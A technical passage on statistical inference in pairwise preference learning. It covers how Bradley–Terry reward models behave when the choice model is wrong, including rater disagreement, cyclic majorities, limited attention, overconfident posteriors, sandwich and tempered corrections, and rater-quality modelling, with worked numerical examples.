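With many pairs, the expected loss is an average that weights each pair by how often people see it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting a Bradley–Terry model minimises this weighted average divergence, whatever process produced the choices.

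The posterior converges to the same point, because the likelihood shrinks exponentially as the total loss grows. If one candidate's average divergence is 0.01 higher than another's, then after 1,000 comparisons the second's likelihood is about 22,000 times higher, which is enough to outweigh most priors. This is why the convexity proof by Shen and colleagues also covers people who don't follow the model. The expected loss still has a single minimum, but it is now at the best-fitting reward.

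Pukdee and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 16 items. They altered the choice probabilities so that no reward function could reproduce them, but kept the best-fitting reward the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error relative to the best-fitting reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, that error fell to 2.8 points with the same amount of data.

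The result requires exactly one best-fitting reward to exist. If everyone chooses B over C and nobody compares C with anything else, there is no best-fitting reward, and the posterior keeps moving towards larger gaps between the rewards of B and C.

If two candidates fit equally well, the posterior may never settle on either. Suppose the analyst allows only reward differences of −1 and 1, and the person is indifferent between A and B. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of a difference of 1 by 2.7, and each choice of B divides them by 2.7, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. After 100 comparisons, there is a 76% chance that the posterior assigns a probability of at least 95% to one of the two wrong values, and more comparisons can reverse which value it favours.

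### A majority for A and a model that prefers B

Suppose 60% of people rank three options in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always chooses according to their own ranking. A then wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of its comparisons with C, and B always beats C.

The analyst shows all three pairs equally often, to a new random person each time, and fits one reward per option. At the lowest point of the loss, the slope with respect to each reward is zero. This means that each option's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. Setting C's reward to zero, we need

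σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A)) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2,

σ(r(B) − r(A)) + σ(r(B)) = 0.4 + 1 = 1.4.

The solution is r(A) = 1.24 and r(B) = 1.55.

| Pair | Share who choose the first option | Best-fitting prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks B first and predicts that most people would choose B over A, although 60% choose A. This happens because everyone prefers B to C, which pushes B's reward well above C's, while only 60% prefer A to C, which keeps A's reward closer to C's. To predict that 60% choose A over B, the model would have to raise A's reward or lower B's, which would worsen its predictions for the other two pairs.

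The average divergence is 0.111 at this solution. Among reward functions that rank A at least as high as B, the lowest possible value is 0.116. This small difference accumulates with each comparison, and after 1,000 comparisons the data typically favour the best-fitting reward over the best of these alternatives by about 160 to 1. If an analyst started with odds of 99 to 1 that A was better than B, roughly 900 comparisons would cancel those odds. With more data, the analyst would become almost certain that B has the higher reward.

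### Which pairs people see

With the same people and the same opinions, the analyst can get a different ranking by changing how often each pair appears.

| Pairs shown | Predicted share choosing A over B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 42% | B, A, C |
| A–B twice as often as each other pair | 50% | A and B tied, then C |
| A–B ten times as often as each other pair | 58% | A, B, C |
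| A–B and A–C equally often, B–C never | 60% | A, then B and C tied |

Showing A with B more often gives more weight to errors on that pair, so the model fits the other pairs less accurately. In the last design, the model gives B and C equal rewards even though everyone prefers B. The analyst has no sign that anything is wrong, because the model predicts every observed choice probability exactly and this design looks the best by the usual measures.

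Shen and colleagues make the same point about their own method. When the choice model is wrong, the pool of comparisons affects which value the posterior approaches, as well as how much the analyst learns about it. When the model is correctly specified, any set of questions that identifies the rewards eventually leads to the same answer.

In our example, a program that chooses its own questions and concentrates on close pairs would rarely ask people to compare B and C, because the answer is always the same. That would move the result towards A. Two programs with different rules for choosing questions could therefore study the same population and each become confident of a different ranking. Random exploration restores consistency when the model is correct, but it doesn't by itself determine which of the two rankings is better.

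Real datasets also differ in the pairs they contain. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with 82% of the test labels. The model trained on SHP agreed with 78%, and those trained on two datasets that emphasise safety agreed with 74% and 75%. The choice of pairs probably explains part of the gap, but the datasets also differed in who labelled the pairs and how.

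### Average win rates and hidden context

When all pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting rewards rank the options by their average win rate against all the others, which voting theorists call the Borda count. This is because each option's predicted win rates must have the same total as its actual win rates, and an option with a higher reward has a higher predicted total. In the example, B ranks first with an average of 70%, followed by A with 60% and C with 20%.

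*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023), which deals with hidden context, meaning information that influenced a choice but is missing from the data. In the example, the hidden context is the group each person belongs to, but it can also vary within one person. A user might rank the options A, B, C when in a hurry and B, C, A otherwise, and the data would look the same as in the example if 60% of the choices were hurried.

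If a share s of people rank the options A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, then A's average win rate is s and B's is 1 − s/2. The Borda count therefore puts A first only if s exceeds two thirds, so A would lose with a 65% majority even with unlimited data.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the analyst wants. B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of people put A last, so someone choosing one dish for a large dinner might reasonably serve B. But an analyst who uses the rewards to predict whether most people prefer A or B gets the wrong answer.

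A system that can serve people separately can also avoid the wrong ranking. If it recorded each person's group, it could give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, and everyone would get their first choice.

Recording only the choices may not be enough to recover the groups. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. For example, if half of a population ranks the options A, B, C and half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. An analyst who gets one choice from each person can't tell these two populations apart, even though the compromise is B in the first and A in the second. Several choices from the same person would help, provided the analyst records who made them.

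### Lukewarm coffee

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "annotator misspecification" for wrong assumptions about how annotators choose. In one of its simulations, two people compare cups of coffee at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and supplies 40% of the answers, and the other likes hot coffee and supplies 60%. The data don't record who answered. When the researchers fitted a model that assumed a single annotator, it generated mostly lukewarm coffee, which neither person likes.

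A rough calculation with average win rates explains this. The temperature scale runs from −10 to 10, and the two ideals are at −2.5 and 2.5. Suppose each person chooses the cup closer to their ideal, and cups are spread evenly over the scale. A cup at the hot drinker's ideal wins 80% of its comparisons, and a cup at the iced drinker's ideal wins 70%. A cup halfway between wins 75%, because both people prefer it to anything very hot or very cold. The fitted reward is therefore nearly flat between the two ideals.

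The damage depends on how the system uses the reward. If the system always served the temperature with the highest reward, it would serve hot coffee and satisfy one of the two people. Dumoulin and colleagues' model generates each temperature with probability proportional to exp(r), so it also serves many of the temperatures in between.

They found the same pattern in a language model. They simulated two annotators, one with a model trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and the other with a model trained on sentences of 30 to 50. After training on 32,768 comparisons from an even mixture of the two, the language model produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's model did.

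For comparison, the researchers simulated a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones. The language model learned to produce short and long sentences and largely avoided medium ones. The failure therefore came from mixing the two annotators' choices, not from an inability to represent two separate peaks.

Assuming the wrong choice rule can also distort inference when there is only one annotator. Dumoulin and colleagues considered an annotator whose ideal text is whatever a model trained on long sentences would write. If this annotator chooses in proportion to the probability of each whole sentence, they prefer a short sentence to a long one 97% of the time, because the probability of a longer sentence is a product of more numbers below one. If they instead adjust for length, they prefer the short sentence only 5% of the time. An analyst can't infer what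 this annotator would like to read without deciding which rule they follow.

### Choices that form a cycle

Some populations have no majority ranking. In a standard example from voting theory, a third of people rank three options A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority's choices are intransitive even though each person's ranking is transitive.

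If all pairs appear equally often, every option wins half its comparisons, so the posterior converges on the best-fitting reward, which gives all three the same value even though every pair has a clear majority. If the analyst shows A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the inferred order becomes A, C, B. The analyst could put any of the three options first by choosing which pair to repeat.

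A cycle of majorities is the most obvious sign of misspecification, but not the only one. For any three options A, B and C, the Bradley–Terry model requires the log-odds of A over C to equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states that for a connected set of pairs, some reward function reproduces the choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds of each option over the next sum to zero around every loop. In the cycle above, each step contributes 0.69, so the total is 2.08.

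The sum of the log-odds around a loop can also differ from zero when the majorities are transitive. If people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C only 55% of the time, the majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but the log-odds add up to 0.61. Pairs that form no loops pass this test automatically, which is why the analyst who never showed B with C got a perfect fit.

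Xing tested the condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, after dropping ties and rarely compared pairs. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of rewards could account for it. Random voting noise would produce some cyclic variation even if the Bradley–Terry model were true, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the fitted model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across these datasets and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

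The Bradley–Terry model is therefore probably wrong for these votes, but not by much. Its average divergence was 0.0034 bits per vote, and some of that was noise. The divergence in the 60/40 example is 0.16 bits, nearly 50 times as large. The evidence against the model also weakened when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each side, and no single loop of three language models stood out. These figures describe overall win rates between language models, which average over many prompts and voters. Choices between individual answers to a single prompt could depart much further from Bradley–Terry.

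Pukdee and colleagues give another condition, this one on how the data are produced. The Bradley–Terry model holds whenever the winning and losing answers to a given prompt are drawn independently of each other. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency among the winners and its frequency among the losers. A developer can meet this condition by taking all the winners from a strong language model and all the losers from a weak one. Creating each winner by editing the loser violates it.

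However, a reward that fits perfectly under this arrangement measures only which of the two language models was more likely to write an answer. If the strong model uses bullet points more often than the weak one, bullet points will raise the reward, whether or not anyone likes them.

### Limited attention

Even someone with a stable reward function may not notice everything that matters to them. Xing describes this with two extra terms. If Δ is the difference in reward that a person would see after considering all the relevant information, the log-odds of their choice are

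η + β × Δ.

The multiplier β represents attention and can differ between pairs. The default η represents influences such as the order or format of the answers. The formula draws on economic models in which people stop gathering information once it is no longer worth the effort, but Xing presents it as a simplification rather than a full derivation from them.

People may split 50–50 between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that people rarely notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent explanation. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

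If β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, it is equivalent to the temperature and changes only the unit of reward. But differences in attention between pairs can reverse the ranking. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. B and C might be short answers, with an obvious mistake in C, while A is long, technical and hard to compare with either. With one set of values for β, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is correct for every pair, but B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so the model puts B first and gives A only a 47% chance of beating it.

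A single careful person could make all these choices, and this case involves no groups with opposing tastes. The error comes from mistaking an obvious difference for a large one.

Defaults can bias the inferred reward without worsening the model's fit. Suppose people tend to choose answers in a familiar format, and this adds the same amount to such an answer's log-odds in every comparison. The log-odds still sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, so the model fits perfectly, but its reward is the true reward plus a bonus for the format.

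More data of the same kind can't separate the effects of preference, attention and defaults. A weak preference with close attention can produce the same choices as a strong preference with little attention, and defaults can hide which option is better. For example, if 60% of people choose A over B, the log-odds are about 0.4, but B could still be better by 1 if a default of 1.4 favours A. Xing proves that, without restrictions on the defaults, any set of rewards is compatible with any set of choice probabilities. When two explanations fit the choices equally well, the posterior favours one over the other only if the prior does.

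Even when the analyst knows β and there are no defaults, low attention increases the number of comparisons needed. To decide whether a reward difference is 1 or −1 with at most a 5% chance of error either way, Xing's bound requires at least 4 comparisons when β is 1 and at least 82 when β is 0.2.

Variation in attention is hard to measure in ordinary preference data because nobody knows the true rewards. Xing therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the right answer in all 31,854 trials. The slope relating the true difference to the log-odds was six times as steep for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive.

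Such variation violates the Bradley–Terry model even if everyone agrees about the rewards. Suppose A, B and C are one unit apart, and half the judges have the steepest slope in the experiment and half the shallowest. A beats B 77% of the time, and B beats C just as often. Under the model, these two figures imply that A beats C 92% of the time, but the true figure is 85%. The ranking remains correct as long as the same mixture of judges sees every pair. If attentive judges see some pairs and inattentive ones see others, a reversal like the one in Xing's example is possible.

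Response times in the experiment contained information that the choices lacked. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Slow answers might therefore help identify close comparisons. However, judging angles is much simpler than judging advice, and a person who misses a hidden flaw may answer quickly.

### How sensitive the rewards are to small errors

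Most models of human choice are at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred rewards. Xing shows that, when choices are close to even, the best-fitting reward is approximately a least-squares fit to the log-odds. If all pairs among n options appear equally often, each option's reward is about the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by n.

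Averaging limits the effect of any one error. With ten options, if the true log-odds for one pair differ from the Bradley–Terry value by 1, the estimated difference between those two options shifts by only about 0.2. If every pair's log-odds can be wrong by up to 0.1, no estimated difference shifts by more than 0.2. In a chain of comparisons, however, errors are not averaged and can add up. If ten pairs link A to K, and each is wrong by 0.1 in the same direction, the estimated difference between A and K is wrong by 1.

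These errors are measured in log-odds, so a tiny error in probability can become a large one when a person almost always chooses the same option. Suppose someone follows the Bradley–Terry model but clicks at random 1% of the time. For a pair with a reward difference of 1, the estimated difference from unlimited data is 0.99. For a pair with a difference of 6.9, the person would otherwise choose the higher-reward option 99.9% of the time. Random clicks reduce that to 99.4% and the estimated difference to 5.1.

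A wrong model of the person therefore distorts estimates of large differences the most. This could matter for an assistant that must weigh a serious harm against many small conveniences, because a few careless clicks would make the harm look less bad than the person thinks it is.

### A defence of the standard method

Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry assumption have worked fairly well in practice, and Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation. Developers rarely pay several people to label the same pair, so Xiao and colleagues study datasets in which every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label. They prove that if one answer beats all the others in such a dataset, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks it first. If the labels contain no cycles, they form a complete ranking, and the fit reproduces it.

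The reason is again the average win rate. With one label per pair, an option's total is its number of wins. Among n options, one that beats all the others has n − 1 wins, and every other option has at most n − 2. Maximum likelihood has no finite estimate for an unbeaten option, but with identical, independent Gaussian priors on the rewards, the posterior mode also ranks the options by number of wins.

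The theorem concerns the labels in the dataset, which may not match the majority in the population. In the 60/40 example, A would beat both B and C in a vote of the whole population. Suppose a different random person labels each of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons in 36% of datasets, B wins both of its in 40%, and the remaining 24% contain a cycle that leaves all three tied, so B is still the most likely winner. If one person labels all three pairs, A wins 60% of the time, because 60% of people prefer it.

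The result also requires one label on every pair and a separate reward for each answer. Xiao and colleagues note earlier proofs that the fit can contradict the majorities when some pairs have more labels than others, or when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Real reward models score answers by their features, so they combine evidence from many prompts. If A, B and C are styles of answer that recur across thousands of prompts, the training data include many comparisons of each pair of styles. The model then fits the overall shares of 60%, 60% and 100%, and again ranks B first.

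When a dataset has several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing each pair's labels with a single label for the majority's choice. In the 60/40 example, A would then have two wins, B one and C none, so A would come first. This method always finds any option that beats every other by majority vote, if the analyst has labels for every pair and gives each option its own reward. But it treats a majority of 51% like one of 99%, so the size of the rewards no longer reflects how strongly people agree.

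Xiao and colleagues also question whether a language model should always produce the majority's favourite, since that ignores everyone else. They propose that if 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, the model should produce them in those proportions. With more than two answers, a language model can match the proportions for every pair only if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. In the 60/40 example, 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, so A would have to appear one and a half times as often as each of them. B and C would then appear equally often, although everyone prefers B to C.

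## How overconfident is the posterior under a wrong model, and what corrects it?

The posterior narrows around a wrong answer as quickly as around a right one. Near the best-fitting reward, the total loss over n comparisons is roughly quadratic, with curvature proportional to n. A poor model has a higher minimum loss because even its best candidate reward predicts badly, but this extra loss is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The posterior's width depends only on the curvature, so a narrow posterior is no evidence that the model fits.

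In the 60/40 example, suppose the analyst shows each new person one of the three pairs at random. After 1,000 comparisons, the 95% credible interval for r(A) − r(B) runs from about −0.5 to −0.1, although a 60% majority for A corresponds to a difference of +0.4. After 100,000 comparisons, the interval is −0.3 ± 0.02. Gelman and Yao stress that Bayesian inference is coherent only conditional on the assumed model.

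One might still hope that the interval correctly describes the uncertainty about the best-fitting reward. That hope can fail too.

### Curvature and the sandwich formula

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out the shape of the posterior when the model is wrong. Let V be the curvature of the expected loss at the best fit, and let Λ be the variance of the slope that a single observation contributes there. With many observations, and under regularity conditions that include a unique best fit,

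posterior variance ≈ V⁻¹/n,

variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate ≈ V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹/n.

The second expression is called the sandwich covariance because Λ sits between two copies of V⁻¹. It measures how much the estimate would vary across repeated studies with new data. If the model is correct, Λ equals V and the two variances agree, which gives the usual Bernstein–von Mises theorem. If the model is wrong, the variances can differ by any amount, although both distributions have the right centre.

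Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with measurements whose standard deviation the analyst takes to be 1. If it is really 2, a nominal 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean 67% of the time. If it is 10, coverage falls to 16%, and if it is 0.5, coverage is over 99.9%. According to the review *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), the sandwich covariance is the smallest variance an unbiased estimator of the best fit can have when the true model is unknown, so a posterior narrower than that doesn't reflect a better use of the data.

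The probability of a yes-or-no answer determines its variance, so the model has no separate standard deviation to get wrong. In the 60/40 example, where every answer comes from a new person, the sandwich formula widens the interval for r(A) − r(B) by only 2%. The uncorrected interval is therefore about right for the best-fitting reward, even though that reward puts B ahead of A. The difference between the two intervals can be much larger when answers depend on one another.

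### Ten answers from each rater

Suppose 100 raters each compare a formal response with an informal one on 10 different prompts. Across the population, people choose the formal response 60% of the time, but some raters like formality more than others. Two choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.3, so they match 66% of the time, compared with 52% for choices by different raters. The analyst fits a Bradley–Terry model with one reward difference and treats all 1,000 choices as independent.

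The best-fitting difference is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which correctly describes the population. Its interval is too narrow, however. With m answers per rater and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is larger than the model assumes by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

The 1,000 answers therefore carry as much information as about 270 independent ones (1,000/3.7). The true standard error is √3.7 = 1.92 times the reported one, so a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 reported standard errors either side of the estimate, extends only 1.02 true standard errors. It contains the population value 69% of the time.

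Collecting more answers from the same people makes the coverage worse:

| Answers from each of 100 raters | Equivalent independent answers | Reported 95% interval for the 60% share | Interval needed | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | ±9.6 points | ±9.6 points | 95% |
| 10 | 270 | ±3.0 points | ±5.8 points | 69% |
| 100 | 326 | ±1.0 points | ±5.3 points | 28% |
| 1,000 | 333 | ±0.3 points | ±5.3 points | 9% |

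These 100 raters can never give more information than about 333 independent answers, however many questions they answer, because the analyst still doesn't know how typical the raters are. Asking 1,000 people one question each would give three times as much information as the last row, with a hundredth of the answers.

Dependence can also make the posterior too wide, and *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) confirms that credible sets can err in either direction. Suppose 60% of a population always choose A and 40% always choose B. An analyst who recruits exactly 60 people from the first group and 40 from the second gets an estimate of 60% every time, yet the posterior is as wide as if the 100 answers were independent.

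### Adjusting the interval for dependence

To apply the sandwich formula to the example, the analyst treats each rater's ten answers as one observation. The curvature V is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 per answer. To estimate Λ, the analyst subtracts the predicted probability from each choice, sums the results for each rater and averages the squared sums. This gives about 0.89 per answer, or 3.7 times V, so the interval widens by the required factor of √3.7 ≈ 1.92.

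This correction needs no model of why a rater's answers resemble one another, but the analyst has to decide which answers to group together. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for language models that judge conversations, reports sandwich standard errors clustered by pair. These allow for dependence between repeated results on the same pair, but not between results on different pairs.

The correction also needs a reasonable number of groups. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive worlds from videos, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 243 judgements from three raters. It calculated intervals by resampling the source videos, keeping all judgements about a video together. It did not resample the raters, and it states that the intervals apply to this group of raters.

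Three people are too few to show how much a wider population would vary. Even for a simple average of three independent values, a 95% interval must extend 4.3 estimated standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. The three raters in *Video2World* agreed on the direction of preference in only 31 of 81 comparisons, so three different raters might well have produced a different ranking.

Some benchmarks do not account for dependence between answers. *HEART* (2026), which compares people and language models at giving emotional support, uses a standard error of √(1/n) for a model that appears in n comparisons. This is probably too small even for independent answers. With ten evenly matched models and every pair compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model implies a standard error 1.8 times as large.

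Another approach is bagging, which *Variational bagging* (2025) develops for approximate posteriors. The analyst resamples the original data many times, computes a posterior for each resample and averages the posteriors. If each resample in our example consists of 100 whole raters drawn with replacement, the variance between resamples is added to the ordinary posterior variance, for a total of 1 + 3.7 = 4.7 times the ordinary variance. The averaged posterior is therefore slightly too cautious, about 13% wider than necessary, and the analyst has to compute many posteriors instead of one.

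### Tempered posteriors

A tempered posterior corrects overconfidence inside Bayes' rule by raising the likelihood to a power η, usually below one:

p(r | D) ∝ p(r) × p(D | r)^η.

Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and η = 0 gives the prior. In the formality example, η = 1/3.7 = 0.27 makes 1,000 answers count as 270 and restores correct coverage.

A single power η can't correct every part of the reward if the dependence between answers varies from part to part. Suppose raters disagree about formality but not about accuracy, so that answers about accuracy are independent. Setting η to 0.27 corrects the interval for formality but makes the one for accuracy 1.92 times too wide. A sandwich correction would adjust each interval separately.

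In practice the analyst must estimate the right power, η. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested four ways of doing so on simulated data. All four worked well when the model was mildly wrong. In linear regressions with severely uneven noise, only generalised posterior calibration consistently reached the intended 95% coverage. This method resamples the data many times, checks how often the resulting intervals contain the original estimate, and adjusts η until that frequency matches the intended coverage. It takes a lot of computation, and Wu and Martin note that nobody has formally proved that it works.

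Their logistic regression test is closer to pairwise choice, because the Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression. The test estimated a threshold, which was how much a patient's measurements must improve before the patient is more likely than not to feel better. The simulated patients did not follow the logistic curve. With a mild departure from it, coverage was reasonable but got worse as the sample grew. With larger departures, all four methods covered the true threshold poorly.

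Tempering could not correct the wrong estimate because it multiplies every candidate's total loss by the same number, which leaves the best-fitting candidate unchanged. In the 60/40 example, tempering with η = 0.4 cuts the odds in favour of B after 1,000 comparisons from about 160:1 to about 8:1, but they return to about 160:1 after 2,500 comparisons.

Wu and Martin obtained correct coverage by replacing the likelihood with a loss that counts how many patients a threshold misclassifies. They then chose η by calibration. Similarly, an analyst who wants to know whether most people prefer A to B could use a loss that counts only direct votes between A and B, which would put A first in the 60/40 example. But the analyst would need direct votes on every pair of interest, and would lose the indirect evidence that lets the Bradley–Terry model work with fewer votes.

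### When tempering changes the answer

Tempering can also correct a posterior that fails to concentrate on the best-fitting candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found this failure in an apparently easy regression problem. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to Gaussian noise with mean zero. On tails, they set both x and y to exactly zero. They then fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 50, using a model in which the noise has the same variance at every x.

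In Grünwald and van Ommen's example, the best fit is a flat line at zero, and the prior gives substantial probability to the simplest model, which contains this line. About half the points lie exactly on the line, yet with 100 points the posterior mean swings up and down, following the noise. In related experiments, the posterior moved towards more complex models as the sample grew. When they removed the points that lie exactly on the line, ordinary Bayesian inference worked well.

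They trace the problem to what they call hypercompression, in which the average of many bad candidates predicts better than any single candidate. For example, suppose a person is indifferent between A and B, and the analyst has two candidates, one predicting a 90% chance of A and the other 10%. Averaging them equally gives 50%, which is exactly right and has an expected loss of 0.69, while each candidate alone has a loss of 1.20. In the regression, the wiggly polynomials similarly combine to predict little noise near the data and more elsewhere, which no single candidate can do. Bayes' rule scores a set of candidates on its combined predictions, so the posterior can favour the wiggly ones even though each is far from the truth.

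The failure therefore requires many candidates relative to the amount of data, and a model whose candidates can combine into something outside the model that is closer to the truth than any single candidate. With a single model of high but finite dimension, the posterior eventually concentrated on the best fit, but it needed vastly more data than it would have under a correct model. Grünwald and van Ommen say their experiments suggest permanent inconsistency but don't prove it.

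Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η by testing candidates one at a time:

1. For a given η, compute the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
2. Calculate how badly each candidate predicts the next observation, and average these losses over the posterior.
3. Repeat for every observation, add up the losses, and pick the η with the smallest total.

In the small example, the score in step 2 would be 1.20 instead of 0.69, because bad candidates would raise the score even when the average prediction is good. SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 for the polynomials, and its predictions were then close to the best possible. Estimating η as another unknown by ordinary Bayesian methods did not reduce the overfitting enough.

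It is less clear how often this happens with preferences. The convexity proof by Shen and colleagues rules out permanent failure for a fixed, finite set of weights, and a single choice has no noise level that could vary between questions. But the posterior can still fail on yes-or-no data when the model is very flexible. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier proof by Grünwald and John Langford that a posterior for a classification problem can fail to concentrate on the best fit even when the prior gives it positive probability. The paper also reports a simulated logistic regression in which the ordinary posterior does badly and a tempered one does much better. Its examples with real data are linear regressions.

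De Heide and colleagues also explain when tempering is guaranteed to work. For some power η̄, every candidate r must satisfy

average of [p(choice | r) / p(choice | best-fitting reward)]^η̄ ≤ 1,

where the average is over the choices people really make. This is the central condition. A correct model meets it with η̄ = 1. If it holds, a tempered posterior with any power below η̄ concentrates near the best fit, at a rate that depends on the prior and the complexity of the model. In the 60/40 example, the condition can hold only for powers up to about 0.75. The ordinary posterior converges there anyway, because the model has only two free rewards.

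A posterior that concentrates on the best fit is useful only if the analyst wants the best fit. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that neither tempering nor SafeBayes can handle every problem caused by a wrong model.

### Modelling differences between raters

The analyst can change the estimate itself by using a more accurate model of how people choose. In the formality example, a hierarchical model could give each rater their own reward difference. The ten answers from one rater are then independent given that rater's taste, so the posterior can reach the right width without adjustment.

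The hierarchical model also estimates the typical rater's preference, which differs slightly from the population share. If the raters' differences follow a Gaussian distribution, the median rater has a difference of about 0.57 and chooses the formal answer 64% of the time, compared with 60% for the population. Averaging over raters pulls the share towards 50%, because strong preferences can't push a probability above 100%. The analyst has to decide whether the typical rater or the overall share matters.

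*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* models differences in care rather than taste. Its method, BBQ (Bayesian Bradley–Terry with rater quality), assumes that rater r makes an informed choice with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

P(r chooses A over B) = q × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q)/2,

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, which all raters share, and q differs between raters.

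The algorithm starts with a guess at the rewards and qualities, then alternates between two steps. First, it uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each choice was informed. Suppose the current rewards give A a 90% chance of beating B. If a rater with a quality of 0.8 picks A, the choice was informed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1) = 88%. If the same rater picks B, the probability is 44%. For a rater with a quality of 0.2, these probabilities are 31% and 5%.

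Second, the algorithm uses these probabilities as weights to update the rewards, so a choice with a weight of 5% counts as a twentieth of a comparison. It also sets each rater's quality to roughly the average weight of their choices. The default prior on quality adds the equivalent of ten choices, nine of them informed, so a few surprising answers do not lower a rater's score much. A round of updates never lowers the estimate's posterior probability, but the algorithm may stop at a local peak instead of the highest one.

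The largest gains came from the study of 28 image-compression methods discussed earlier. Of its 112 raters, 50 had passed tests of colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality. The table below shows how often each analysis method ranked the official competition winner first when the researchers resampled the raters. Crowd-BT is an older method that also estimates rater quality.

| Raters | Plain Bayesian Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
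|---|---|---|---|
| 50 screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 62 unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All 112 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

With unscreened raters, BBQ found the winner in 61% of samples and the plain model in 24%. Kendall's tau with the full official ranking was nearly the same, at 0.843 for BBQ and 0.837 for the plain model. Screening raters helped more than using BBQ did, since the plain model with screened raters did far better than BBQ with unscreened ones on almost the same number of comparisons. BBQ's main practical benefit was that adding the unscreened raters to the screened ones barely reduced its accuracy, while the plain model lost 24 points.

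Part of the gap in the last row may come from the choice of prior, because the stronger Gamma prior discussed earlier nearly closes it. BBQ also depends on its prior, and its accuracy on the full dataset dropped to 80% with a prior that assumed nearly all raters were reliable. BBQ can distinguish careful raters from careless ones only when it has several raters with several comparisons each. Otherwise, it does about as well as the plain model.

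*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* discloses that Mabyduck, which employed two of the researchers, paid for the image study. The clearest evidence for BBQ therefore comes from data funded by a company with a commercial interest, although the dataset is public and others can repeat the analysis.

### Carelessness and disagreement

BBQ can recover preferences that careless answers would otherwise obscure. In the previous section's example, a model that accounts for the 1% of random clicks recovers the true reward difference of 6.9 with enough data, instead of the 5.1 it would estimate by ignoring them.

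But BBQ measures quality by agreement with other raters, and people can disagree for good reasons. Suppose 60% of raters always choose A over B and 40% always choose B. If the prior is weak, BBQ's best fit gives the first group a quality near 1, the second a quality near 0, and A a much higher reward than B. It treats the second group's consistent answers as random, so the reward difference implies near-unanimous support for A even though 40% of raters prefer B.

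There is also a second, lower peak in which the B group is reliable and the A group is guessing, and the algorithm could stop there if it started nearby. Treating dissent as error may be reasonable when people judge which image looks more like an original, but it is much harder to justify for questions of taste or values.

The model still assumes that comparisons are independent once the rewards and qualities are fixed, and it leaves out effects such as the order of the options. In the formality example, it could not represent a rater who consistently prefers informal answers, so estimating quality would not reliably correct the overconfidence.

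### Models of bias and false belief

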